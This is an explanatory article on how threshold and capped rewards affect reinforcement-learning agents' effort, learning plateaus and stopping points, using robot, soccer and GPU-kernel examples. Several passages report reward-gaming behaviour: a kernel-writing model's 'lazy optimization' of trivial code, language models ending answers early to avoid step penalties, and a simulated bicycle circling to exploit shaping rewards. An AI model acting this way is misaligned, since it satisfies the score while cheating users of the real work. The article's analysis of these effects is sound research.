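# How reward thresholds affect a reinforcement-learning agent's effort after the target is met

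## What it means to stop at a threshold

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. People design the reward and often tie it to a target. For example, the reward might be 1 if a robot's hand reaches the goal position or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Such a threshold reward jumps at a set level of performance and is flat above it, so an agent that barely clears the level receives as much reward as one that clears it easily. Training on this reward might therefore produce agents that stop trying, or stop improving, once they meet the target.

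The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In a language model, the policy is the network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An episode is one run at the task from start to finish: in the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, it lasts 1,000 time steps by default. A rollout is one complete attempt, sampled from the policy. What the agent learns to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards:

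$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write and revise GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. It set γ to 0.4, so each revision was credited with 0.16 of the score of the kernel two revisions later. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used γ = 1 on a similar task, so each revision received full credit for all later scores.

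Training alternates between collecting rollouts and updating the policy. Each training update makes the actions in better-than-usual rollouts more probable and those in worse ones less so. A rollout's advantage, which is its score minus a baseline, measures how much better or worse than usual it is. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, computes the baseline from other rollouts on the same problem. In one version of their experiment, Baronio and colleagues sampled 16 answers per task, subtracted the group's mean score from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation. The advantages therefore depend only on score differences within the group. On a saturated problem, where all 16 answers earn the maximum score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that update.

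### Three ways to stop

An agent may ease off within an episode once it has reached the target. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) includes a walking task for the Cheetah robot in which the reward grows with forward speed up to 2 metres per second and no further. Once the robot reaches that speed, it could use as little force as possible to maintain it for the rest of the episode, or it could accelerate to 3 metres per second for no extra reward. Easing off in this sense is a change in behaviour during a single run, and the policy may have finished training long before.

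Stalling over training is a separate problem, in which the policy stops improving over many updates once most of its rollouts meet the target. Liu and colleagues tracked the share of their model's kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference code, and the share that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast. The first share rose steadily, while the second levelled off after about 100 training steps. The model would rewrite a trivial part of the computation and leave the slow parts alone, which they call "lazy optimization". The reward they describe kept increasing up to a speedup of 3, so a flat reward just above the lower threshold cannot explain the plateau.

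A trained agent may also end a long task early because its result looks good enough. The agent is not being updated at this point, and it may not receive any reward. The standard for good enough can come from habits acquired in training or from the instructions. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) allowed their kernel-writing agent up to 200 turns per task at evaluation, with written instructions to repeat the optimization until its kernel was at least 5% faster than the output of torch.compile, the compiler in the PyTorch machine-learning library. An agent that stops at 6% has followed those instructions. This behaviour is called satisficing, which means seeking an outcome that meets a set standard, known as the aspiration level, instead of the best outcome.

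Reduced effort within an episode and a lack of improvement over training can occur separately. A policy trained with a pass-or-fail reward may make little effort in the second half of every episode and still improve over training, because it meets the target more and more reliably. Another policy may stop improving during training even though it uses every turn available to it.

### Effort, performance and plateaus

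Effort is what an agent spends on doing better: steps, tokens, attempts, force. Performance is how well it does. A running robot makes the difference easy to see. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) gives the reward of an older Half Cheetah version as

$$r_t = \dot{x}_t - 0.1\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2,$$

that is, forward speed minus a tenth of the squared size of the action (the torques on the joints). Speed has no cap, but force has a price. Since a gain in speed and a saving in force both raise the total, the total alone does not reveal which of them happened. The Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* returns forward progress and control cost as two separate numbers, which is what an observer needs in order to tell a robot that has slowed down from one that has learned to run more cheaply.

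For agents that write code, effort means mostly tokens and turns, and it can move in the opposite direction from performance. When Baronio and colleagues trained their model to revise its kernels over several turns, its answers first became shorter and later grew again, while the reward climbed steadily. When Dai and colleagues left out the preliminary training of the critic, the network that estimates how well an attempt is going, the agent's attempts became excessively long, but its kernels averaged only 1.00 times the speed of torch.compile's, against 2.11 times with the full procedure. A fall in token use is thus weak evidence that an agent has stopped improving its work.

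A plateau is a stretch of training, or of one long task, in which measured performance stops rising. To interpret one, an observer has to know how far above or below the threshold it lies. If performance settles just above the threshold, the threshold is a plausible cause. If it settles far above, something else probably sets the limit, such as the hardware or the agent's ability. If it settles below, the agent has never regularly reached the range where better performance earns no extra reward, so the lack of extra reward there is unlikely to have caused the plateau.

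Baronio and colleagues saw this last kind of plateau when they trained their model to write each kernel in a single turn. The reward levelled off after 50 steps, although it had no cap. On test tasks, the best of the trained model's 16 attempts averaged only 0.85 times the baseline's speed, with failures counted as zero. They attribute this to many kernels earning nothing despite being one small fix away from working, and to the model favouring correctness over riskier ways to gain speed.

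### One program under several rewards

Suppose an agent must rewrite a program so that it runs faster than a baseline. The speedup is the baseline's runtime divided by the new version's runtime, so a speedup of 2 means the new version takes half as long. The table gives the reward for four correct versions of the program.

| Reward | Speedup 1.0 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 | More for 5 than for 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
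| Pass-or-fail, threshold at 1.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Milestone, steps at 1.05 and 1.58 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Capped: the speedup, up to 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | Yes, but no more than for 3 |
| Uncapped: the speedup itself | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Relative, while the agent's bar is at 1.05 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | No |
| Relative, once the bar has risen to 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |

A milestone reward rises in steps at several set levels. The one in the table follows Dai and colleagues, who gave −1 for an incorrect kernel and 1 for a correct one. A correct kernel earned 2 if it cut more than 5% off the runtime of PyTorch's ordinary execution, and 3 if it also cut more than 5% off the runtime of torch.compile. A 5% cut in runtime is a speedup of about 1.053. To put both steps on one scale, the table assumes that the compiled program runs 1.5 times as fast as the ordinary one,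 which places the upper step at a speedup of about 1.58. The milestone reward is more informative than a pass-or-fail reward below that point, but both are flat above it. Adding a step at a speedup of 4 would distinguish a speedup of 2 from one of 5, but not 5 from 10.

A capped reward grows with performance up to a limit. Liu and colleagues used a cap of 3, plus one point for correctness, partly because a timing error could otherwise produce an enormous reward. How much a cap matters depends on whether the agent can reach it. In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) let the running Cheetah's reward grow with speed up to 10 metres per second, but *GeMPO* (2026) notes that the robot cannot physically run that fast. The task therefore amounts to running as fast as possible, while the walking version has a reachable flat region above its limit of 2 metres per second. The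 baseline also affects how easily an agent can reach the cap. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) places its cap at a speedup of 16 over a program on an ordinary processor, which is easier to reach than the same speedup over other GPU code.

The slope below the cap also varies. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) adds a speed reward of 0.375 × (log₂ *s*)² for a speedup *s*, up to a maximum of 1.5. The reward is 0.007 at a speedup of 1.1, 0.375 at 2, and 1.5 at 4 and beyond. A 10% improvement therefore earns almost no speed reward, although it would earn the full amount under the pass-or-fail reward. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a smooth curve instead of a hard cap. A kernel about as fast as the output of TorchInductor, a PyTorch compiler, earns close to 0.5. The reward approaches 1 as kernels get faster, so extra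 speed always increases it, but by less and less.

Only the uncapped reward preserves the whole difference between speedups of 2 and 5. Baronio and colleagues used an uncapped reward that gave any correct kernel 0.3 plus its speedup. Such a reward does not necessarily train better agents, since Dai and colleagues obtained faster kernels with their milestones than with an uncapped speed ratio.

A relative reward compares an attempt with the agent's own recent attempts. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) used one for a packing problem. They set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the agent's recent scores and gave +1 for a score above it and −1 for a score below. At any one moment this is a threshold reward, and with the threshold at 1.05 it sorts the four programs the same way pass-or-fail does. But the threshold rises as the agent's scores improve, so a speedup of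 2 that once earned +1 later earns −1. When a score equaled the threshold but wasn't perfect, they chose +1 or −1 at random. If ties had always earned +1, the agent could have kept collecting the reward without improving.

GRPO compares rewards within a group after the reward function has produced them. If a pass-or-fail function gives speedups of 1.1x and 5x the same reward of 1, subtracting the group mean cannot recover the difference between them.

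### Sparse rewards and threshold rewards

A threshold describes how the reward changes as performance rises. Researchers often call threshold rewards "sparse", but sparsity describes how often a reward arrives. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, observe that only a handful of the studies that discuss sparsity define it. They define a reward as sparse when the share of possible transitions that earn more than the base reward, typically zero, is far below 1. A transition is a move from one state to another through some action. In one of their examples, 3 of 101 transitions earn more than the base reward, a density of about 0.03. The definition does not depend on whether the reward grows with the quality of the result.

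Other papers define "sparse" by the shape of the reward. *Learning by Playing* (2018) describes a sparse reward problem as one in which the agent earns a constant 1 within a small distance of the goal and 0 elsewhere, which is a threshold reward. Tassa and colleagues apply "sparse" to rewards that take only the values 0 and 1. One of theirs gives 1 whenever a swinging pole is within 30 degrees of vertical, an arc that covers a sixth of the circle. This reward is flat within the arc, since a perfectly upright pole earns no more than one that leans by 29 degrees, but it is not rare for an agent that has learned to balance the pole, which collects it at nearly every step. In work on language models, "sparse" usually refers to timing. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls rewards from human feedback sparse because they arrive only at the end of a sequence.

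A reward can be sparse without having a threshold. In the packing problem of Laterre and colleagues, the agent places items one at a time and receives no reward until all are in place. In two dimensions, it then receives C\*/C, where C is the width plus height of the smallest box around the items and C\* is the width plus height of an ideal box. If the items have a total area of 100 and the ideal box is 10 by 10, C\* is 20. An arrangement that needs a 10-by-12 box earns 20/22, or 0.91, and one that needs a 10-by-11 box earns 20/21, or 0.95. The agent is rewarded only once per episode, but a tighter packing always earns more, up to a perfect one. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded their model after every turn, but the reward stopped growing at a speedup of 3.

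A sparse reward makes learning hard early on, when the agent rarely or never earns anything, whereas the flat part of a threshold reward matters only after the agent has begun to succeed. Experiments that change both sparsity and flatness at once cannot separate their effects. Dai and colleagues compared two rewards that differed in shape but not in frequency. They scored the kernel either by milestones or by the raw ratio of runtimes, and in both cases the agent received its reward only at the final token of an attempt.

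## Theory: what a threshold reward gives an agent reason to do

Suppose an agent has finished learning and always takes the actions with the highest expected return. It rewrites a program and can predict the result of every edit. Its reward is 1 if the final version reaches a speedup of 1.05 and 0 otherwise. Speedups of 1.06 and 5 both earn 1, so every plan that leads to either one is optimal. Above the threshold, the reward therefore gives the agent no reason either to keep editing or to stop.

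Effort therefore falls only if something else, such as a penalty on effort, favours the easier of two policies that earn the same reward. If a designer subtracted a small penalty for force from the Cheetah robot's capped walking reward, the best policy would hold 2 metres per second with as little force as possible.

Training methods often include terms that break the tie differently. One is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* as a guard against policies that settle on a single behaviour too early. With this bonus, the best policy above the threshold spreads its choices over all the actions that keep the reward, whether easy or hard. Another common term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. Among answers that pass,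 the best policy then keeps the reference policy's proportions. If the earlier model produced small speedups nine times as often as large ones, the optimal policy does the same. A language model trained this way may stop just above a threshold because the earlier model usually did, even though stopping there saves it nothing.

### How far above the threshold to aim

Real agents cannot control their results precisely, so an agent that aims exactly at the threshold will often fall short. A simple model illustrates how large a margin above the threshold is worth the extra effort. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a published result.

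The agent chooses an effort *e*. The quality of its work is *e* plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. The reward is 1 if quality reaches the threshold *t* and 0 otherwise, and each unit of effort costs *c*. Extra effort is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of passing by more than it costs. At the best effort above zero, the two rates are equal:

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{e-t}{s}\right) = c$$

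Here φ is the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve. The equation has two solutions, one as far below *t* as the other is above it. The lower solution is a local minimum of the agent's payoff and the upper one a local maximum, with the margin

$$e - t = s\sqrt{-2\ln\!\left(cs\sqrt{2\pi}\right)}.$$

A local maximum could still be worse than making no effort, so the table compares the two for a threshold of 1 and a cost of 0.5.

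| Noise *s* | Margin at the local maximum | Probability of passing | Expected payoff | Payoff with zero effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 99.8% | 0.484 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 97.9% | 0.377 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 83.3% | 0.091 | 0.023 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 69.6% | 0.016 | 0.077 |

The margin protects the agent against falling short through bad luck. An agent with precise control needs only a small margin, so its average result is just above the threshold. As noise increases, the agent aims higher, until the noise is so large that effort is no longer worthwhile. In this example, the agent switches to zero effort at a noise level of about 0.6. A margin of 0.2 is therefore not evidence that an agent values quality for its own sake.

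The margin depends much less on the penalty for effort than on the shape of the reward. With noise of 0.1, reducing the penalty per unit of effort from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the margin only from 0.20 to 0.27. If the reward were the quality itself, each unit of effort would add 1 to the reward and incur a penalty of 0.5 at every level, so the agent would keep adding effort until it had no more to give.

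The height of the threshold also determines whether the agent tries to reach it. With noise of 0.1 and a cost of 0.5, aiming for the target is better than doing nothing only if the threshold is below about 1.75, because above that the cost of the effort outweighs the reward.

If effort is free, noise gives the agent a reason to aim above the threshold, because more effort always makes failure a little less likely. But this incentive soon becomes negligible as the margin grows. With noise of 0.1, raising the margin from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the probability of passing by about 0.13 percentage points.

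### Targets with a deadline

The agent in the model above chooses its effort once, but in a long task it can adjust its effort as it sees how it is doing. McMillen and Veloso (2007), in *Thresholded Rewards*, studied agents that collect points over a fixed number of steps and then receive a reward that depends only on how their total compares with a threshold. Their motivating case was robot soccer, where goals matter only for deciding who wins. The final reward is 1 for a lead, 0 for a tie and −1 for a deficit.

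In their example, a team chooses one of three plays at every step. The table gives the probability that each side scores during a step. The last three columns, calculated from these probabilities, give the expected final reward when one step remains.

| Play | Team scores | Opponent scores | Ahead by 1 | Tied | Behind by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
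| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.99 |

A team that is ahead by one goal gains nothing from scoring again, so its best choice is the defensive play, which limits the opponent's chances. A team that is behind by one loses unless it scores, and conceding another goal doesn't change that result. It should therefore choose the offensive play, even though that play concedes twice as many goals as it scores. Only a tied team should choose the balanced play, which has the best expected goal difference.

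With one step left and a lead of two, every play earns a reward of 1. Whenever the lead or deficit is larger than the number of steps left, the team gets the same final reward whichever play it chooses. McMillen and Veloso's program chose the balanced play in these positions only because that was its default. A different default could have had the team attack or defend until the end for the same final reward.

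In a 120-step game, a team that always plays to maximize its expected goal difference wins 44.2% of the time and loses equally often. The optimal policy for the thresholded reward wins about 50% of the time and loses about 35%. McMillen and Veloso also generated 5,000 random variants in which the opponent was more likely to score than the team, whichever play the team chose. In these games, maximizing goal difference gave an average final reward of −0.07, compared with 0.20 for the policy that took the score and the clock into account.

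The threshold therefore affects how much risk the agent should take, as well as how much effort it should make. Suppose a coding agent has one turn left and must submit whatever version of the program it has at the end. A rewrite has a 30% chance of achieving a speedup of 2, a 20% chance of breaking the program, and a 50% chance of leaving the speedup unchanged. If the current speedup is 1.06 and the threshold is 1.05, the agent should leave the program alone, because the rewrite would cut its probability of reward from 100% to 80%. If the current speedup is 1.04, it should try the rewrite, which raises that probability from 0 to 30%. Under an uncapped reward equal to the speedup, with 0 for a broken program, the rewrite is the better choice even at 1.06, because its expected reward is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.06 = 1.13.

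The best policy for a threshold reward depends on the score and the time left. To find it, McMillen and Veloso build an enlarged problem in which each state combines the original state, the number of steps remaining and the points so far. For their three-state game of 120 steps, the enlarged problem has about 43,200 states. They then work backwards from the last step, where the final reward is known. An agent that cannot observe its score cannot ease off when it meets the target, so it can only learn behavior that works well on average.

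They also tested agents that ignored the threshold early in the game. On 60 of the random variants, an agent that considered it only in the last 80 of the 120 steps averaged 0.161, close to the optimum of 0.170. In these games, most of the value of adapting to the score came late. The same analysis applies outside games. In *Unknown Rewards in Finite-Horizon Domains*, McMillen and Veloso consider how difficult the words sent to human transcribers should be if the aim is to finish a document by a deadline.

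### Rewards for finishing sooner

A robot soccer game has a fixed length. In many other tasks the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, so succeeding early saves time. Whether the agent has a reason to succeed early depends on the discount factor γ.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 50 steps is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, at the start. If the agent gets there in 25 steps, the same reward is worth 0.778. A sparse pass-or-fail reward can therefore keep encouraging the agent to get faster long after it succeeds every time.

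Without a discount, this incentive disappears. *Exercise Solutions*, a set of answers to Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, reproduces a question about a robot in a maze. The robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and its rewards are undiscounted. After a while it shows no improvement in escaping. If the episode continues until the robot gets out, a long route and a short one both return 1, so the robot already earns the maximum.

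Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning set the discount factor γ to 1. When the only reward comes at the end of the answer, a correct answer of 200 tokens therefore has the same return as one of 2,000 tokens.

Discounting gives the agent no reason to exceed a threshold, and it can add a reason to stop there. Suppose the coding agent reaches a speedup of 1.06 after 10 turns and receives its reward of 1 when it submits. With γ = 0.99 per turn, submitting at once is worth 0.904, while working for another 10 turns to reach a speedup of 2 would reduce this to 0.818. Without a discount, the agent would be indifferent between the two. The walking Cheetah, by contrast, has a fixed episode length and receives a reward at every step, so discounting encourages it to reach 2 metres per second quickly but doesn't affect what it does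 above that speed.

A strong discount can also make a fast policy more valuable than a more reliable one. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 98% of the time in 50 steps and a hasty one succeeds 90% of the time in 25. With γ = 0.99, the careful policy has a value of 0.98 × 0.605 = 0.59 and the hasty one 0.90 × 0.778 = 0.70. With γ = 0.999, the careful policy has the higher value, 0.93 compared with 0.88.

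Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem for tasks with a pass-or-fail reward at the end. Let *p* be a policy's probability of success and *L* the average length of its successful attempts. When γ is close to 1, the expected return is approximately

$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr].$$

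As γ approaches 1, the term in *L* shrinks and differences in *p* dominate. The paper shows that, for a finite set of policies, when γ is close enough to 1 but still below 1, the best policy has the highest available success rate and, among the policies with that rate, the shortest successful attempts. How close γ must be depends on the task and the available policies.

Their experiments with language models agree with the theory. They trained models on mathematics problems with and without a discount, which they applied only to the reasoning tokens and only to the reward for correctness. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the discount shortened the average answer of Qwen2.5 7B from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. It shortened Llama 3 8B's average answer from 125 tokens to 109, while accuracy went from 80.9% to 81.1%. The accuracies match closely partly because,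 for each model, they reported the discount that gave the shortest answers among those that had not reduced accuracy in training. On a smaller model, stronger discounts reliably shortened the answers but could make them less accurate.

Discounting future rewards more heavily can also make an agent less persistent. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a lower discount factor on the correctness reward made a model switch approaches more often and quickly abandon lines of reasoning that did not seem to lead immediately to an answer.

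A penalty per step is another way to reward speed. With no discount and a penalty of 0.005 per step, success after 50 steps is worth 0.75 and success after 25 steps is worth 0.875. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small step penalty as equivalent to discounting in tasks of this kind. A larger penalty can differ considerably from discounting, because it also applies to failed attempts.

Suppose an agent solves a hard problem 20% of the time and uses 50 steps whether it succeeds or fails. With γ = 0.99, an attempt is worth 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.12, so trying is better than giving up immediately, which is worth 0. With the step cost, which totals 0.25 over 50 steps, an attempt is worth 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so giving up immediately is better. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this effect in language models, which can end an answer early to avoid the accumulating penalty instead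 of solving the problem. A language model can do this because it can emit the end-of-answer token at any point, whereas a robot in a maze with no exit but the goal has to reach the goal to stop the penalty.

Step costs can help an agent that has not yet found the goal. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalizing each action makes the search for a goal tractable for some learners. Earlier work had found that the search time could grow exponentially with the size of the problem. An agent that receives 0 everywhere except at the goal has no reason to prefer one action to another until it first reaches the goal. With a penalty, every action it tries begins to look worse than those it has not tried, which leads it to explore.

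### Why learning slows near the target

A learner may never find an optimal policy, even if one exists. Training on a pass-or-fail reward slows as success becomes common, even when a better policy would earn more reward on average.

The simplest case is an agent with a single adjustable number θ that succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}.$$

This is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the expected reward is *p*. Policy-gradient methods change θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, which is

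$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p).$$

The slope is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. If the learner takes small steps in proportion to the slope, and going from 50% to 90% takes 13 units of training, then going from 90% to 99% takes another 95, and reaching 99.9% takes about 900 more. On a chart of success against training time, this looks like a plateau. The slope at a success rate of 1% is also 0.0099, which is why sparse rewards make the beginning of training slow too.

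At a success rate of 99%, a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.01 over the average reward, and a failed one has an advantage of −0.99. The 1% of attempts that fail account for 99% of the expected update. A small GRPO group will often contain no failures, in which case the problem is saturated and gives no signal.

This slowdown is not peculiar to thresholds. Suppose an agent chooses between strategy A, with probability *p*, and strategy B, and the two earn the rewards *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>. The slope is then

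$$p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B).$$

Any reward produces a small slope when the agent almost always chooses the same strategy. A threshold also makes the reward difference between two passing strategies exactly zero. Suppose strategy A gives a speedup of 5, strategy B gives a speedup of 1.1, and the agent chooses each half the time. An uncapped reward has a slope of 0.25 × (5 − 1.1), or about 0.98. If both strategies pass, a pass-or-fail reward has a slope of 0, even though the agent has plenty of data on each.

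With noise, an agent past the threshold still has some reason to improve, because a higher average quality makes passing more likely. In the earlier model with noise of 0.1, the probability of passing rises at a rate of 4.0 per unit of average quality when the agent is exactly at the threshold. The rate is 0.54 at a margin of 0.2, 0.044 at 0.3 and 0.000015 at 0.5. If the reward were the quality itself, expected reward would rise at a rate of 1 at every margin. The threshold reward therefore gives a stronger incentive up to a margin of about 0.17 and a much weaker one further out. A designer who only needs the agent to reach the target may do better with the threshold reward, but it gives the agent little reason to improve far beyond the target.

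Learning can also stop because the agent stops exploring. In *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning*, McMillen (2006) built a learner that explores at random until it finds a good enough policy. The user specifies a target total reward and the probability with which the agent should reach it. The agent regularly simulates its best current policy and, if enough simulations reach the target, stops exploring and follows that policy.

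McMillen tested the learner in a corridor of 20 squares. The agent starts at one end, near several squares that give half a point per step, and the square at the far end gives a full point. Over 1,000 steps, the agent can collect almost 500 points nearby, but it has to find the far end to get 500 or more. With a target of 500, the learner reached the target in 38% of trials, compared with 11% for the best version of a standard method that explores at random with a decreasing probability. The ambitious target helped because it kept the agent searching until it found the far end.

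The same rule can leave the agent with a poor policy when the target is low. McMillen gives the example of a target of 200 points. An agent that alternates between a half-point square and an empty one collects a little under 250 points, which meets the target. Staying on the half-point square would earn nearly 500, but an agent that has stopped exploring may never discover this. Similarly, the agent in the coding example might find one small trick for a 6% speedup and never try the rewrite that would double the speed.

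### Rewarding progress towards the target

Designers often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress so that an agent does not have to wait for its first success. These added rewards can change what the agent has reason to do. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and receives 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a move forward and a move back together earn +1. The bicycle can repeat the pair indefinitely, so going in circles earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle in 1998 and saw it ride in circles around its starting point for this reason.

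Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns the additional reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When γ = 1, a move forward that raises the potential by 3 points earns 3 extra points of reward, and the move back loses them. Circling now earns no extra reward, and the bicycle is still penalized for each move.

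The proof for a whole episode takes one line. When the agent adds up its discounted shaping rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. For an episode of *T* steps that starts in *s*₀ and ends in *s*<sub>T</sub>, this leaves

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is set to zero at the end of the episode, as is usual, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀) whatever the agent did. Shaping thus shifts the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change, and an optimal policy for the shaped reward is also optimal for the original one. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of shaping reward can guarantee this.

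Shaping speeds up learning because the agent gets feedback on each move before it has ever reached the goal. In one experiment Klassen presents, an agent has to cross a grid to the opposite corner, and each move goes in the intended direction with a probability of at least 0.8. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the number of moves still needed, and the potential is the negative of that estimate. Agents with this potential learned faster than agents without it. A perfect potential would equal the true value of each state, so the agent could judge a move by its immediate reward alone.

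Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the speed-up another way. It concerns agents that learn by estimating the value of each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that such an agent, when given shaping rewards, makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial estimates already include the potential. Like a good first guess, this kind of shaping influences which actions the agent tries early on, while the original reward still determines which are best.

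For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot give an agent a reason to exceed a threshold. Suppose a designer wants a coding agent to exceed the required speedup of 1.05 and uses the program's current speedup as the potential, with γ = 1. The program starts at a speedup of 1. An agent that stops at 1.1 gains 0.1 in shaping reward, then loses 1.1 when the episode ends and the potential drops to zero. An agent that reaches 2 gains 1, then loses 2. Both receive a shaping total of −1 plus the threshold reward of 1, so their returns are still equal.

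If the designer leaves out the deduction at the end, the agent that reaches 2 keeps its extra 0.9 points and has an incentive to go further. But this changes the task by adding an uncapped reward for speed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* similarly distinguishes between rewarding the agent for improvements in the potential and giving it the potential itself as a reward at every step. In the second case, an agent can get more reward by holding a better state for longer, so the reward can favour policies that the original task did not.

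Shaping also does little for a learner that scores only whole attempts. In GRPO, all rollouts in a group start from the same problem, so with γ = 1 the shaping rewards add the same constant to every score, and subtracting the group's mean removes that constant.

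## How a plateau is measured and traced to the reward

Suppose a coding agent trains on a pass-or-fail reward, and its average reward levels off at 0.9. The agent may have stopped improving because faster programs earn nothing extra, but the same curve could have other causes. The programs may still be getting faster, since the average stays at 0.9 whether the passing programs have speedups of 1.1 or 5. A tenth of the tasks may be impossible, which would make 0.9 the highest possible average. The agent may have settled on one habit and stopped exploring, like McMillen's learner with its low target. The model may be too small, or a flaw in the training setup may be limiting it. Or the researcher may have ended the run when the score seemed good enough, before any further improvement could appear.

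### When a task counts as solved

Cart Pole, a common beginner's task, illustrates several of these problems. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. According to the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of test environments, the agent receives 1 point per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart reaches the edge of the display, or 500 steps have passed. The time limit therefore caps the return at 500, even though the reward for each step has no threshold. An agent that could balance the pole for an hour scores the same as one that would have dropped it at step 501.

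Gymnasium also lists a "reward threshold" for Cart Pole, which its *Register and Make* page defines as the score at which an agent counts as having learnt the environment. The threshold is 475 for the 500-step version, although another edition of the *Cart Pole* page gives 500. The threshold does not affect the reward, so an agent that passes 475 still earns a point for every further step.

The threshold matters if a researcher uses it to decide when to stop training. In Fehu, a package for the OCaml programming language with its own version of Cart Pole, the threshold is an average of at least 475 over 100 consecutive episodes. An agent meets it exactly with 90 episodes of 500 steps and ten of 250. If training ends there, the researcher cannot tell from the results whether the agent would have learned to avoid such short episodes.

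Gymnasium offers another reward for the same task, which gives 0 for every step and −1 if the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. The undiscounted return is −1 whether the pole falls after 20 steps or after 400. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is −0.83 for the earlier fall and −0.02 for the later one, so longer balancing still earns a higher return. If the average balancing time rose from 20 steps to 400, a chart of steps per episode would show the improvement, but a chart of undiscounted returns could stay flat at −1.

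### Measuring performance apart from the reward

A researcher can avoid this mistake by recording a performance score that has no cap and does not depend on the reward. For the coding agent, that means recording the correctness and speedup of every program, preferably on tasks outside the training set. The average speedup alone can mislead, because if 99 programs have a speedup of 1 and one has a speedup of 50, the average is 1.49.

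KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, comes with a measure that is less sensitive to such outliers. Its fast<sub>p</sub> is the share of programs that are correct and reach a speedup of at least *p*:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{program } i \text{ is correct and } s_i \ge p\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of programs, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the speedup of program *i*, and the bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Of the two shares that Liu and colleagues tracked, fast<sub>1</sub> kept rising and fast<sub>1.2</sub> levelled off. Whether a run has reached a plateau can therefore depend on the choice of *p*. Plotting fast<sub>p</sub> against all values of *p* avoids that choice, and the area under the curve equals the average speedup with failures counted as zero.

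The distribution of margins shows whether the passing programs cluster just above the threshold, but the tasks themselves can cause such a cluster. If most of the programs can be sped up by only 7%, every competent agent will end up near 1.07. Results on the same tasks from an agent trained without the threshold can show whether larger speedups were possible.

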